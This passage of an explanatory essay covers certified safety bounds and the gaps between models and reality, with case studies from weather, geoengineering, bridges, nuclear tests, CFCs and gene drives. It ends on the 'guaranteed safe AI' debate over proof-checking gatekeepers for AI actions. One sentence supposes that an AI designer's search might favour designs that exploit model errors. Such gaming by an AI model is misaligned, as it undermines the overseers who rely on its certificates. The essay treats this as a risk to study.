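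Even the Lyapunov exponent can have a certified upper bound. Oeri and Goluskin (2022), in *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents*, found bounds for the Lorenz system that are correct to at least five digits. Such a bound covers the worst trajectory in the region, where errors can grow much faster than on a typical one. Near the resting state at the origin, for example, errors grow with an exponent of about 11.8, compared with 0.906 on a typical trajectory.

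### Tucker's proof

For decades, mathematicians had only simulations as evidence that typical trajectories in Lorenz's system follow a chaotic pattern called a strange attractor. Computers round off numbers and chaos magnifies the rounding errors, so the pattern could in principle have been a very long cycle. Stephen Smale put the question on his list of 18 problems for the next century, and Warwick Tucker solved it by computer, as *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) recounts.

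Tucker chose a flat surface that trajectories cross repeatedly and covered part of it with small rectangles. For each rectangle, the computer calculated an area certain to contain the next crossing of every trajectory that starts there. All these areas lay within the original set of rectangles, so the set is an invariant. The computer also checked that the flow stretches each rectangle, which is why nearby trajectories separate. Trajectories that pass close to the origin slow down too much for this method, so Tucker described them with algebraic formulas and proved limits on the errors. A checker can verify the rectangles one at a time, much as the nodes of a network check their own labels.

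According to *Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives*, Tucker proved that the attractor is robust, meaning it survives small changes to the equations, and that it has a unique physical measure. Almost all trajectories that start near the attractor therefore have the same long-run averages, even though nobody can predict where any of them will be.

These methods work best on small systems. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (2025) extends the work on exponents and includes an example with six variables. By comparison, even a small version of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, uses more than five million numbers to describe the atmosphere.

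### How far ahead weather is predictable

The usual estimate for the limit of weather forecasting is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this estimate to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early model. In more detailed models, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

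AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and now rival the best physics-based models, but they seem to get the growth of small errors wrong. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig divided typical starting errors by 1,000. The tiny errors grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz had argued they should, but Palmer reports that they did not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the training data, which leave out small and fast changes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but missed the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on the full data reproduced something like that growth, but their forecasts were about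 seven times worse.

The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps lasted only 2.0 days but showed much faster error growth. Some of this loss may instead come from running the one-hour version 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect.

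Newer AI weather models produce ensembles of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. However, one model, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of the expected spread at scales of about 400 kilometres, and the spread did not catch up. The other three began with about as much spread at that scale as the atmosphere allows, so their spread had no room to grow rapidly. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021.

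Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing growth may not be a fault. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions in hindsight so that its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced ten-day error by an average of 86 percent. In 61 forecasts with a longer adjustment period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They argue that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, so the atmosphere may be more predictable than Lorenz argued.

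The adjustments may partly correct GraphCast's own errors, though. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, which could use only part of the adjusted data, its error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. But forecasts adjusted to match only the first 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, so the adjustments did more than fit the weather used to make them. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in advance.

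A model can forecast well and still misrepresent how small disturbances grow. An engineer who used a model with this flaw to test whether a small release into the atmosphere could have large effects might conclude that the release is safer than it is.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading tiny reflective droplets about 20 kilometres up. Volcanoes provide some evidence that it would work. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur cooled the world by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

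We can make claims about the global average despite chaos. The heat stored in the oceans, land and air can serve as an auxiliary function. It changes at a rate equal to the sunlight the Earth absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space. If the climate settles into a steady pattern, the absorbed sunlight and radiated heat must be equal on average, however the weather varies.

We cannot calculate how much cooler the Earth will be from this equation alone, because the cooling also depends on clouds, ice and water vapour. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by 2.5 to 4 degrees. If the climate responds to aerosols in the same way, reflecting one extra watt per square metre would cool it by about 0.6 to 1.0 degrees. This range comes from uncertainty about the climate's response, and better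 weather observations would do little to narrow it.

People affected by the aerosols would care about more than the global average:

| Claim | Type of claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The world will be at least half a degree cooler over 30 years | Global average | How strongly the climate responds |
| A region's average rainfall will fall by less than 5 percent | Regional average | Models disagree about regions |
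| Severe droughts will not become twice as common | Probability of an event | The same, with few past droughts to learn from |
| No severe drought will happen there in 2050 | Particular event | The forecast horizon |

The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project compares different climate models on the same scenarios. Their results agree that enough aerosol would lower the average temperature, and that offsetting all the warming from greenhouse gases this way would leave the world with less rain on average than before the warming. The results differ on how much sulphur a given amount of cooling requires and on how rainfall would change in many regions. Agreement between models is weaker than a certificate, because the models may share the same mistake.

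Testing regional claims against real observations would be slow. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall typically varies by 20 percent around its average, and the aerosols reduce the average by 5 percent. If the years are independent, we would need about 128 years of records before the injections and 128 years after them for the change to be twice its standard error. Climate models can average out the chaos by simulating the same decades many times, but we can observe those decades only once.

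A change this small could still matter. If rainfall follows a bell curve, a drought that used to happen in 5 percent of years would now happen in about 8 percent. Roughly three out of every eight such droughts would be due to the aerosols, but nobody could tell which ones. A government that wanted compensation for a particular drought could show only that the aerosols had made it more likely.

AI climate models may be less reliable at predicting the effects of aerosols than their weather forecasts suggest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that simple data-driven models with missing variables fail to reproduce how a system responds to external forcing. Aerosols would be a larger and longer forcing than any in the weather records used to train these models.

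### Controlling a chaotic system

One reply is that people do not have to predict a system if they can keep correcting it. A person can balance a broom on her hand without predicting its path, because she moves her hand when she sees the broom begin to fall.

Suppose an error e grows at the rate λe, and a controller can push against it with a strength of at most U. Once the error is larger than U/λ, even the strongest push cannot reverse it. If the sensors cannot detect errors smaller than δ, the controller must respond within

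(1/λ) ln(U/(λδ)).

This is the forecast horizon again, with U/λ as the largest acceptable error. Making the sensor ten times more precise or the push ten times stronger adds the same small amount of time. A pencil is much harder to balance than a broom because its error grows faster. During a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the error of a 15-centimetre pencil grows about sevenfold, while that of a 1.2-metre broom about doubles.

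Controlling a system therefore requires sensors that detect errors early, actuators (devices that apply corrections) strong enough to correct them, and enough time to act. Chaos can help, because a small push at the right moment may have a large effect. But a controller cannot correct an act that nobody can interrupt or reverse, so the designers of such an act have to rely on a certificate they obtained beforehand.

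Aerosol injection meets these conditions for a few averages. Satellites and thermometers measure the Earth's temperature, which changes slowly enough for people to adjust the injections every year. In some climate simulations, a controller varies the injections at four latitudes to hold three temperature measures near their targets: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. The controller can start with a rough estimate of how strongly the climate responds and correct it later. But adjusting the injections at four latitudes cannot hold rainfall at a chosen level in each of 50 regions.

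The controller also has to keep working. Most of the droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. If the injections stopped after offsetting strong warming for decades, most of that warming would probably return within a decade or two. A certificate would therefore have to include a claim that governments will keep running the programme, which the equations of fluid motion cannot establish.

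## Interactions that the model leaves out

A certificate for Lorenz's system proves what will happen to anything that obeys his three equations. If a force that the equations leave out also acts on a real fluid, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to that fluid.

An interaction missing from a model cannot be detected from the model's equations, so measuring the starting state more precisely does not help. Chaos, by contrast, does show up in the model, so an engineer can calculate the Lyapunov exponent, work out the forecast horizon and avoid making claims beyond it.

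In the earlier example of the weight on a spring, friction changed the energy at the rate E′ = −v². Suppose something nearby responds to the weight's motion by pushing it in the same direction with a force κv. Then E′ = (κ − 1)v², and the swing keeps growing if κ is greater than 1. As with the two machines that overheated together, an engineer who tested the weight and spring alone would find nothing wrong.

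### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 with up to 2,000 people on it at a time. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two of the bridge's engineers from the firm Arup, reports that the bridge moved up and down as they had predicted, but also swayed sideways until many people had to hold on to the balustrades. The sway reached 7 centimetres, according to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*. The bridge closed two days after opening.

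Bridge designers at the time paid little attention to sideways forces from walkers. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that a walker pushes sideways about a tenth as hard as downwards, and that designers assumed the pushes of people walking out of step would roughly cancel. They left out the walkers' response to the bridge. Arup's crowd tests showed that the average sideways force per walker is proportional to the deck's sideways velocity, just like the force κv on the weight. Each walker therefore cancels some of the bridge's damping (its tendency to stop swaying). If the bridge has damping c and each walker cancels an amount k, the damping disappears when the number of walkers reaches c/k.

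The error was large. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gives the bridge's measured damping as about 1 percent of critical damping, the level at which a structure returns to its resting position without swinging past it. For a dense crowd, Arup decided the central span needed more than 20 percent. The repair used 37 fluid dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car.

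Researchers still disagree about why walkers have this effect. Arup's explanation was that a slight sway makes people fall into step with the bridge, which increases the sway. Belykh and colleagues argue that the instability causes people to walk in step. If two people push sideways with equal and opposite force, their pushes cancel. But if the deck moves left under them, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's leans less. The pushes then no longer cancel, and the net force is in the direction of the movement. On Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, a crowd set off two kinds of sideways sway at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. This is hard to explain if walkers have to fall into step first. More damping works under either explanation.

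Some engineers already knew about the effect. *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (Newland, 2003) cites a 1993 paper that described it on a bridge of similar size, and in 1975 someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. An AI that had read the whole literature might well have caught this omission, but the literature would not give it the same help with an interaction that nobody had observed.

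### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The usual explanation is that the designers' model left out a nuclear reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute over particle colliders, presents the test as an example of incomplete modelling. About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which the designers counted on as fuel. The rest was lithium-7, which their model supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 and release tritium, another fuel.

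Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They agree that the early calculations treated lithium-7 very crudely. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one route to tritium at about a seventh of the modern value for the reaction, and by July Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern one. But when they recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with theirs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood. The gap in the model was real, but it probably did not cause the error that people blamed on it for decades.

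*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the yield of 15 megatons was within the upper limit the designers had calculated for safety purposes. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure to set safety distances for aircraft and other protection for personnel. This may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

That limit on the energy released was sound, but it did not protect the people on nearby atolls because it did not limit where the fallout would land. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that it would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because the size of the mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes.

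### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. He demonstrated their safety by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it. He was right, because CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground.

For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they eventually drift into the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that ultraviolet light there would split off their chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

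- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step. It can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

Even after this warning, modellers failed to predict the worst of the damage. In the early 1980s their models predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy several percent of the world's ozone. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. The modellers were looking for ozone loss and knew that chlorine caused it. Their models included reactions between gases but left out the reactions that mattered most over Antarctica, which occur on the surfaces of icy cloud particles and turn relatively harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones.

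### Isolation and worst-case bounds

One defence is to isolate a design from everything it might affect. Isolation is useful for testing, but it also requires evidence that it will hold. The CFCs in refrigerators circulated in sealed pipes, and they escaped because pipes leaked and people threw old refrigerators away. A world-altering design cannot stay isolated once it is in use, because its purpose is to affect the world.

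Another defence is to allow for any disturbance up to some size. The oscillator's second certificate did this for every push of strength d or less, including pushes that nobody had thought of. It also covers weak feedback. If the weight starts at rest, the certificate guarantees a speed below about 2.3d, so a feedback force κv stays within the limit d as long as κ is less than 0.43. But if κ is greater than 1, raising d does not help, because the force grows with the motion and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. To rule this out, the designer needs a limit on how strongly the surroundings respond, which is hard to justify if she does not fully know them.

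### Limits from energy and mass

Conservation laws apply to every interaction physicists know of, and probably to undiscovered ones. A sealed device whose only energy source is a one-megajoule battery can heat at most about three litres of water from 20 degrees to boiling, whatever its mechanism. Similarly, designers can put an upper limit on a bomb's yield by assuming that all its fuel reacts, without knowing the reaction rates.

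Such a limit covers only the energy inside the device, but a device can release far more energy from its surroundings, as a match does when it starts a forest fire. To limit the total effect, the designer has to include all the energy that the device could release this way, which usually makes the limit too large to be useful.

Limits on mass fail similarly for catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being used up. At peak production, factories made roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year, while the atmosphere contains about three billion tonnes of ozone. Those CFCs contained about one chlorine atom for every 4,000 ozone molecules. If each atom could destroy only one molecule, a year's production would remove less than 0.03 percent of the ozone. But each atom can destroy about 100,000, so the small mass of CFCs does not guarantee that the damage will be small.

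When a process might spread on its own, the designer has to compare rates. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air. Even with generously high assumed reaction rates, they found that the hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. This resembles the small-gain condition, since each stage of burning would produce less than the next stage needs. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

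### Staged trials

Engineers can also start small and scale up while watching for problems. This works best when problems grow gradually. The Millennium Bridge's swaying did not, and Ingenia warns that a bridge's good behaviour below the critical number of walkers is no guide to its behaviour above it.

Suppose a bridge with 1 percent of critical damping sways once a second. When it is empty, a sway takes 11 seconds to shrink by half. With half the critical number of walkers, it takes 22 seconds, and the bridge still seems steady. With twice the critical number, the sway doubles every 11 seconds. A trial with half the critical number could have revealed the danger, but only if someone had timed how long the sway took to die away.

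Staged trials can also miss delayed harms. People used CFCs for more than 40 years before Molina and Rowland warned of the danger, so a ten-year trial in one city would have found nothing. An act that people can carry out only once, at full scale, cannot be tested in stages.

### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

Sometimes the interactions in question have already happened in nature. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole or some other object that could destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. When one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts strikes a stationary proton, the collision is as energetic as those the LHC was designed to produce. A 2008 safety review for CERN, which runs the collider, estimated that the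 Earth had already experienced as many such collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would produce.

This argument doesn't require a list of possible interactions, because any unknown process that could turn such collisions into a disaster has already had many chances to do so.

But the conditions have to match. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through, whereas the LHC's two beams collide head-on and could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. They calculated that any black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed such stars, yet astronomers observe very old ones. The stars also help because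 the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, given that nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed.

*The Black Hole Case* asks whether the theory behind the collider's safety argument could be as flawed as the Los Alamos calculations. The cosmic-ray argument seems less vulnerable, since it depends mostly on what has failed to happen, although the step about dense stars does require theory. (How to put a number on the chance of a flaw is a separate question.)

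Few new designs have such a record. CFCs, for example, did not accumulate in the stratosphere until people released them. A design that achieves something unprecedented probably does so by creating conditions that have rarely or never occurred in nature.

### Designs that copy themselves

All these defences become weaker if a device can make copies of itself, as some proposed nanomachines would. Suppose a certificate shows that one device weighs a gram and can do only a tiny amount of damage. If the number of devices doubles every day, together they will weigh more than 1,000 tonnes after 30 days. They take the material and energy from their surroundings, so the limits on a single device do little to limit the total.

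The total is also very sensitive to the rate of copying. Let r be the average number of copies each device makes before it stops working. If r is below 1, a single device leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) devices in all, counting itself. That is 10 devices for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99. If an overlooked food source raised r from 0.99 to 1.01, the expected number would instead grow until something ran out.

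The designer also cannot list the surroundings in advance because copies, unlike a bridge, spread to places that nobody studied. The copies may differ from the original too. If one copy in a billion has a change that matters, a trillion copies will include about a thousand with such a change, and the certificate covers none of them.

A designer can restore a limit by making the copies depend on something that only the operators supply. In 2015 two groups of biologists engineered bacteria that need an artificial amino acid to live. In tests on more than a hundred billion cells of the best strains, none survived without it. A certificate for such bacteria has to show that nothing in the environment can replace the amino acid, a much narrower claim than one about everything the bacteria might do.

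### Gene drives

This remedy doesn't help when a design is meant to spread, as a gene drive is. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The most common kind uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

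Let p be the drive's share of all copies of the target gene, and let h be the fraction of normal copies that it converts in animals with one copy of each kind. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p + hp(1 − p).

An ordinary harmless gene has h = 0, so on average its share does not change. With h = 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 percent spreads like this:

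| Generation | Share of gene copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

A harmful drive can spread too. While it is rare, its share would grow by a factor of about 1.9 per generation if carriers had as many offspring as other animals, so it can still increase if they have 40 percent fewer.

The main obstacle is resistance. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by rejoining the ends, which can change the sequence so that the drive can no longer cut it. If the altered gene still works, natural selection favours it. Andrew Hammond and colleagues observed this in caged mosquitoes in 2017. Their drive, which damaged female fertility, spread at first and then declined as resistant genes replaced it. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues targeted part of a gene called doublesex that hardly varies between mosquitoes, presumably because most changes are harmful.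 Their two caged populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations, and resistance did not spread.

Cage populations are much smaller than wild ones, though. Suppose one gene copy in ten million acquires a mutation that blocks the drive but leaves the gene working. Ten generations of 600 mosquitoes carry 12,000 copies of the gene, so such a mutation would appear in only about one cage experiment in 800. A wild population of a billion mosquitoes would have about 200 of these mutations in every generation.

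Resistance may stop a gene drive from working as intended, but it does not reliably prevent the drive from spreading. In 2018 Charleston Noble and colleagues modelled CRISPR drives with realistic rates of resistance. They found that releasing a few animals would probably still spread the drive widely through the local population and into others connected by even a little migration. An escape from a field trial could therefore have much the same effect as a deliberate release.

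The P element is a less reassuring natural precedent than the cosmic rays. This piece of DNA, which copies itself around the genome, entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species. It spread through wild populations worldwide within a few decades in the twentieth century, and has since entered a third species. A biologist who certified its effects on the species it came from would have had no reason to include the other two.

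Some researchers are trying to design gene drives that stop. In a daisy-chain drive, the parts sit at separate places in the genome, and each part helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears, then the second does, and eventually the drive runs out. The designer can therefore try to prove a limit on the total spread, assuming the chain stays in order. Its inventors acknowledge that a rare DNA rearrangement could join the chain into a loop, with every part helping another, and the drive could then spread indefinitely.

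## The gap between a certified model and the thing built

The proof that a daisy-chain drive runs out assumes that the parts of the chain stay in order. If a rearrangement joined them into a loop, the proof would still be correct but would not apply to mosquitoes carrying the loop. The model-reality gap is any such difference between the model and the built object in its real surroundings that could make a certified claim false of that object.

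The engineer certified the beam with fixed ends for a load of 16M/L² but used it only up to 12M/L². The beam shows three ways a gap can arise between a certified model and the thing built.

- The model may have wrong parameters or laws. Steel that was 10 percent too weak lowered the beam's limit to 14.4M/L². If the steel is so cold that it snaps instead of yielding, the safe theorem does not apply at all.
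- The built object may differ from the design. If a builder forgets the welds that fix the ends in the walls, the beam merely rests on its supports and collapses at 8M/L².
- The environment may fall outside the stated assumptions. If someone installs a water tank above the beam, the load may exceed 16M/L².

Rechecking the certificate would reveal no mistake in any of these cases. The engineer's safety margin protects people from the weak steel but not from the missing welds.

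### Bugs in verified software

Verified software provides a good record of such gaps, because researchers can look for faults in programs that come with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each let several servers keep consistent copies of the same data. All three have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs:

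| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, a tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

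Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Chapar's servers, for example, needed the network to deliver every message exactly once, but they used a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. Code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified program also crashed. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that listed the missing entries ran out of memory, a failure the proof did not cover.

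One of the specification bugs was an omission. Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect each request to take effect only once, even if the network duplicates it. IronFleet's program ensured this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

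Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none, although mature systems without proofs have many. The faults they found were in the parts that connect verified code to everything else, which are typically only a few hundred lines long. They caution that they studied only three research prototypes and may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base.

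Xuejun Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In 2011 they described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. This exposed hundreds of bugs, including errors in the optimising stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose translation is proved to preserve a program's behaviour.

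CompCert had faults outside the proof. Six bugs that produced wrong results were in its unverified first stage. Two others came from its description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for a certain number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers that do not fit, such as 44,432. The next program in the chain happened to reject them. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part. By early 2011, tests using about six years of processor time had found no wrong results from the version under development.

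In other systems, engineers verify only the design, and programmers write the code separately. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, a blog post by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, considers this practice for Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. It argues that even when there is a proof about the design, the code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions.

These results support the case for certificates, since the proofs seem to have removed nearly all errors from the parts they covered. But computers are an unusually favourable case, because engineers built the processor, disk and network to written standards, and a programmer could have looked up most of the assumptions that failed. Someone designing a machine to work in the atmosphere has no such standards to consult for its surroundings.

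### First versions of chips, proteins and genomes

Chip designers check their designs thoroughly before manufacture, but the first version usually needs changes. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on chips reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at around 30 percent, falling to 24 percent in the survey before 2024.

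Some of the fall from 24 to 14 percent may be an artefact. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey began recruiting people differently in 2024, so figures from then on are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but Siemens EDA surveyed only 320 people working on such chips in 2026, and 5 percent of them is 16 people. The measure is also strict, since a single fault that requires a new version counts as a failure.

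Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished product can fail even when every block of the chip is correct and every formal property passes. The company, which sells verification software, does not claim to know the cause, but it suggests that the hardest failures increasingly arise where separately verified assumptions meet, for instance between the software and the power supply. Contracts between parts are meant to solve this problem, but engineers can write a contract only for an interaction they have thought of.

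AI-designed molecules and organisms have a shorter record, and success rates depend heavily on the task:

- In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Across 12 targets, an average of 46 percent of the designs they tested worked.
- The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16 percent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model attached to their targets.
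- Samuel King and colleagues used AI models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.
- Claudio Zeni and colleagues asked their model MatterGen for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its proposals and measured 169.

None of these designs came with a proof, so the figures measure how well the models predict, and newer models may do better. But a certificate based on the same models would have had the same errors. The designs had also passed computer screening before anyone made them, and roughly 95 percent of the genomes that passed did not work.

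A failed design does little harm in a laboratory, because researchers can discard it and keep the 16 that work. Operators with a single chance cannot select designs this way. "Success" also has a narrow meaning here, since an antibody that attaches to its target in a dish may still harm a patient.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report states that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

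P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound),

where the vertical line means "given that the argument is".

In their example, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The first term adds about one in a billion, which hardly changes the total. The true risk is therefore about a thousand times what the report states. Using the same formula, we can compare several ways of improving the report:

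| Change | Chance of harm, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1.001 |
| The report's own figure falls to one in a trillion | 1.000 |
| The chance of a flaw falls to one in 10,000 | 0.101 |
| A second, independent argument gives the same assurance | 0.002 |

(The last row assumes that the risk is one in a billion if at least one of the arguments is sound.)

Once the stated risk is very small, reducing it further is almost useless. A second argument helps a great deal, but only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two proofs about the same model would both fail if the model left something out.

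The one-in-a-thousand figure for a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They accept that a flaw could also mean the real risk is lower than stated. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher.

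*The Black Hole Case* raised this worry about particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, one of the physicists who answered the objection about slow black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. For the overall risk to be that low, the chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw would also have to be below 10^−40. Even if each were one in a trillion, the product would be 10^−24, 10^16 times too large.

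A formal proof is the extreme case, because it makes P(harm | sound) zero, but the total probability of harm can still be well above zero. Ord and colleagues calculate P(sound) by multiplying the probability that the theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the probability that the calculations are correct. If these are 99.9, 99 and 99 percent, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 2.1 percent. A proof checker that removed all calculation errors would reduce it to about 1.1 percent. That reduction is worth having, but almost all the remaining risk comes from the model, which the checker does not examine.

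These probabilities are guesses, and people may disagree about them by a factor of a hundred. The guess about how likely a flaw is to cause harm is especially doubtful if an AI produced the design, since its search might favour designs that exploit errors in the model.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework "guaranteed safe AI". In Tegmark and Omohundro's similar proposal, a gatekeeper checks an AI's proof before the AI's proposed action can affect the world. Both depend on proofs about a model, so critics have focused on whether anybody could build one that is good enough.

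In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could soon give formal guarantees about the physical world for the threats that matter most. He pointed out that no physical system in use today has such a guarantee about its behaviour. Engineers used formal methods on the Perseverance rover's software, but not on its landing on Mars. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

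Dickson considers biology even harder. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson replied that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state. Researchers at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

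Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never meant to prove which DNA is safe. A board of biosafety experts would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the DNA machine cannot make anything else. This seems a good answer for the machine, because engineers can design it to be easy to verify. The answer does not help with a new organism designed by an AI, which would not be on the list. To add the organism, the board would need the biology that Dickson says is missing.

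Omohundro cites Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience. These laws should hold for energies below about 10^11 electronvolts per particle, while breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. If Carroll is right, a design is unlikely to fail because of an undiscovered force. But engineers rarely derive a material's behaviour from fundamental laws, and instead use approximate models with measured parameters. The designers of Castle Bravo got its yield wrong by a factor of more than two, although the error did not involve any unknown laws of physics.

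Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in 2025 that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as its ranges certainly contain the true values, as the range for the walls beside the row of cells does. The designer then does not need to measure the starting state completely either.

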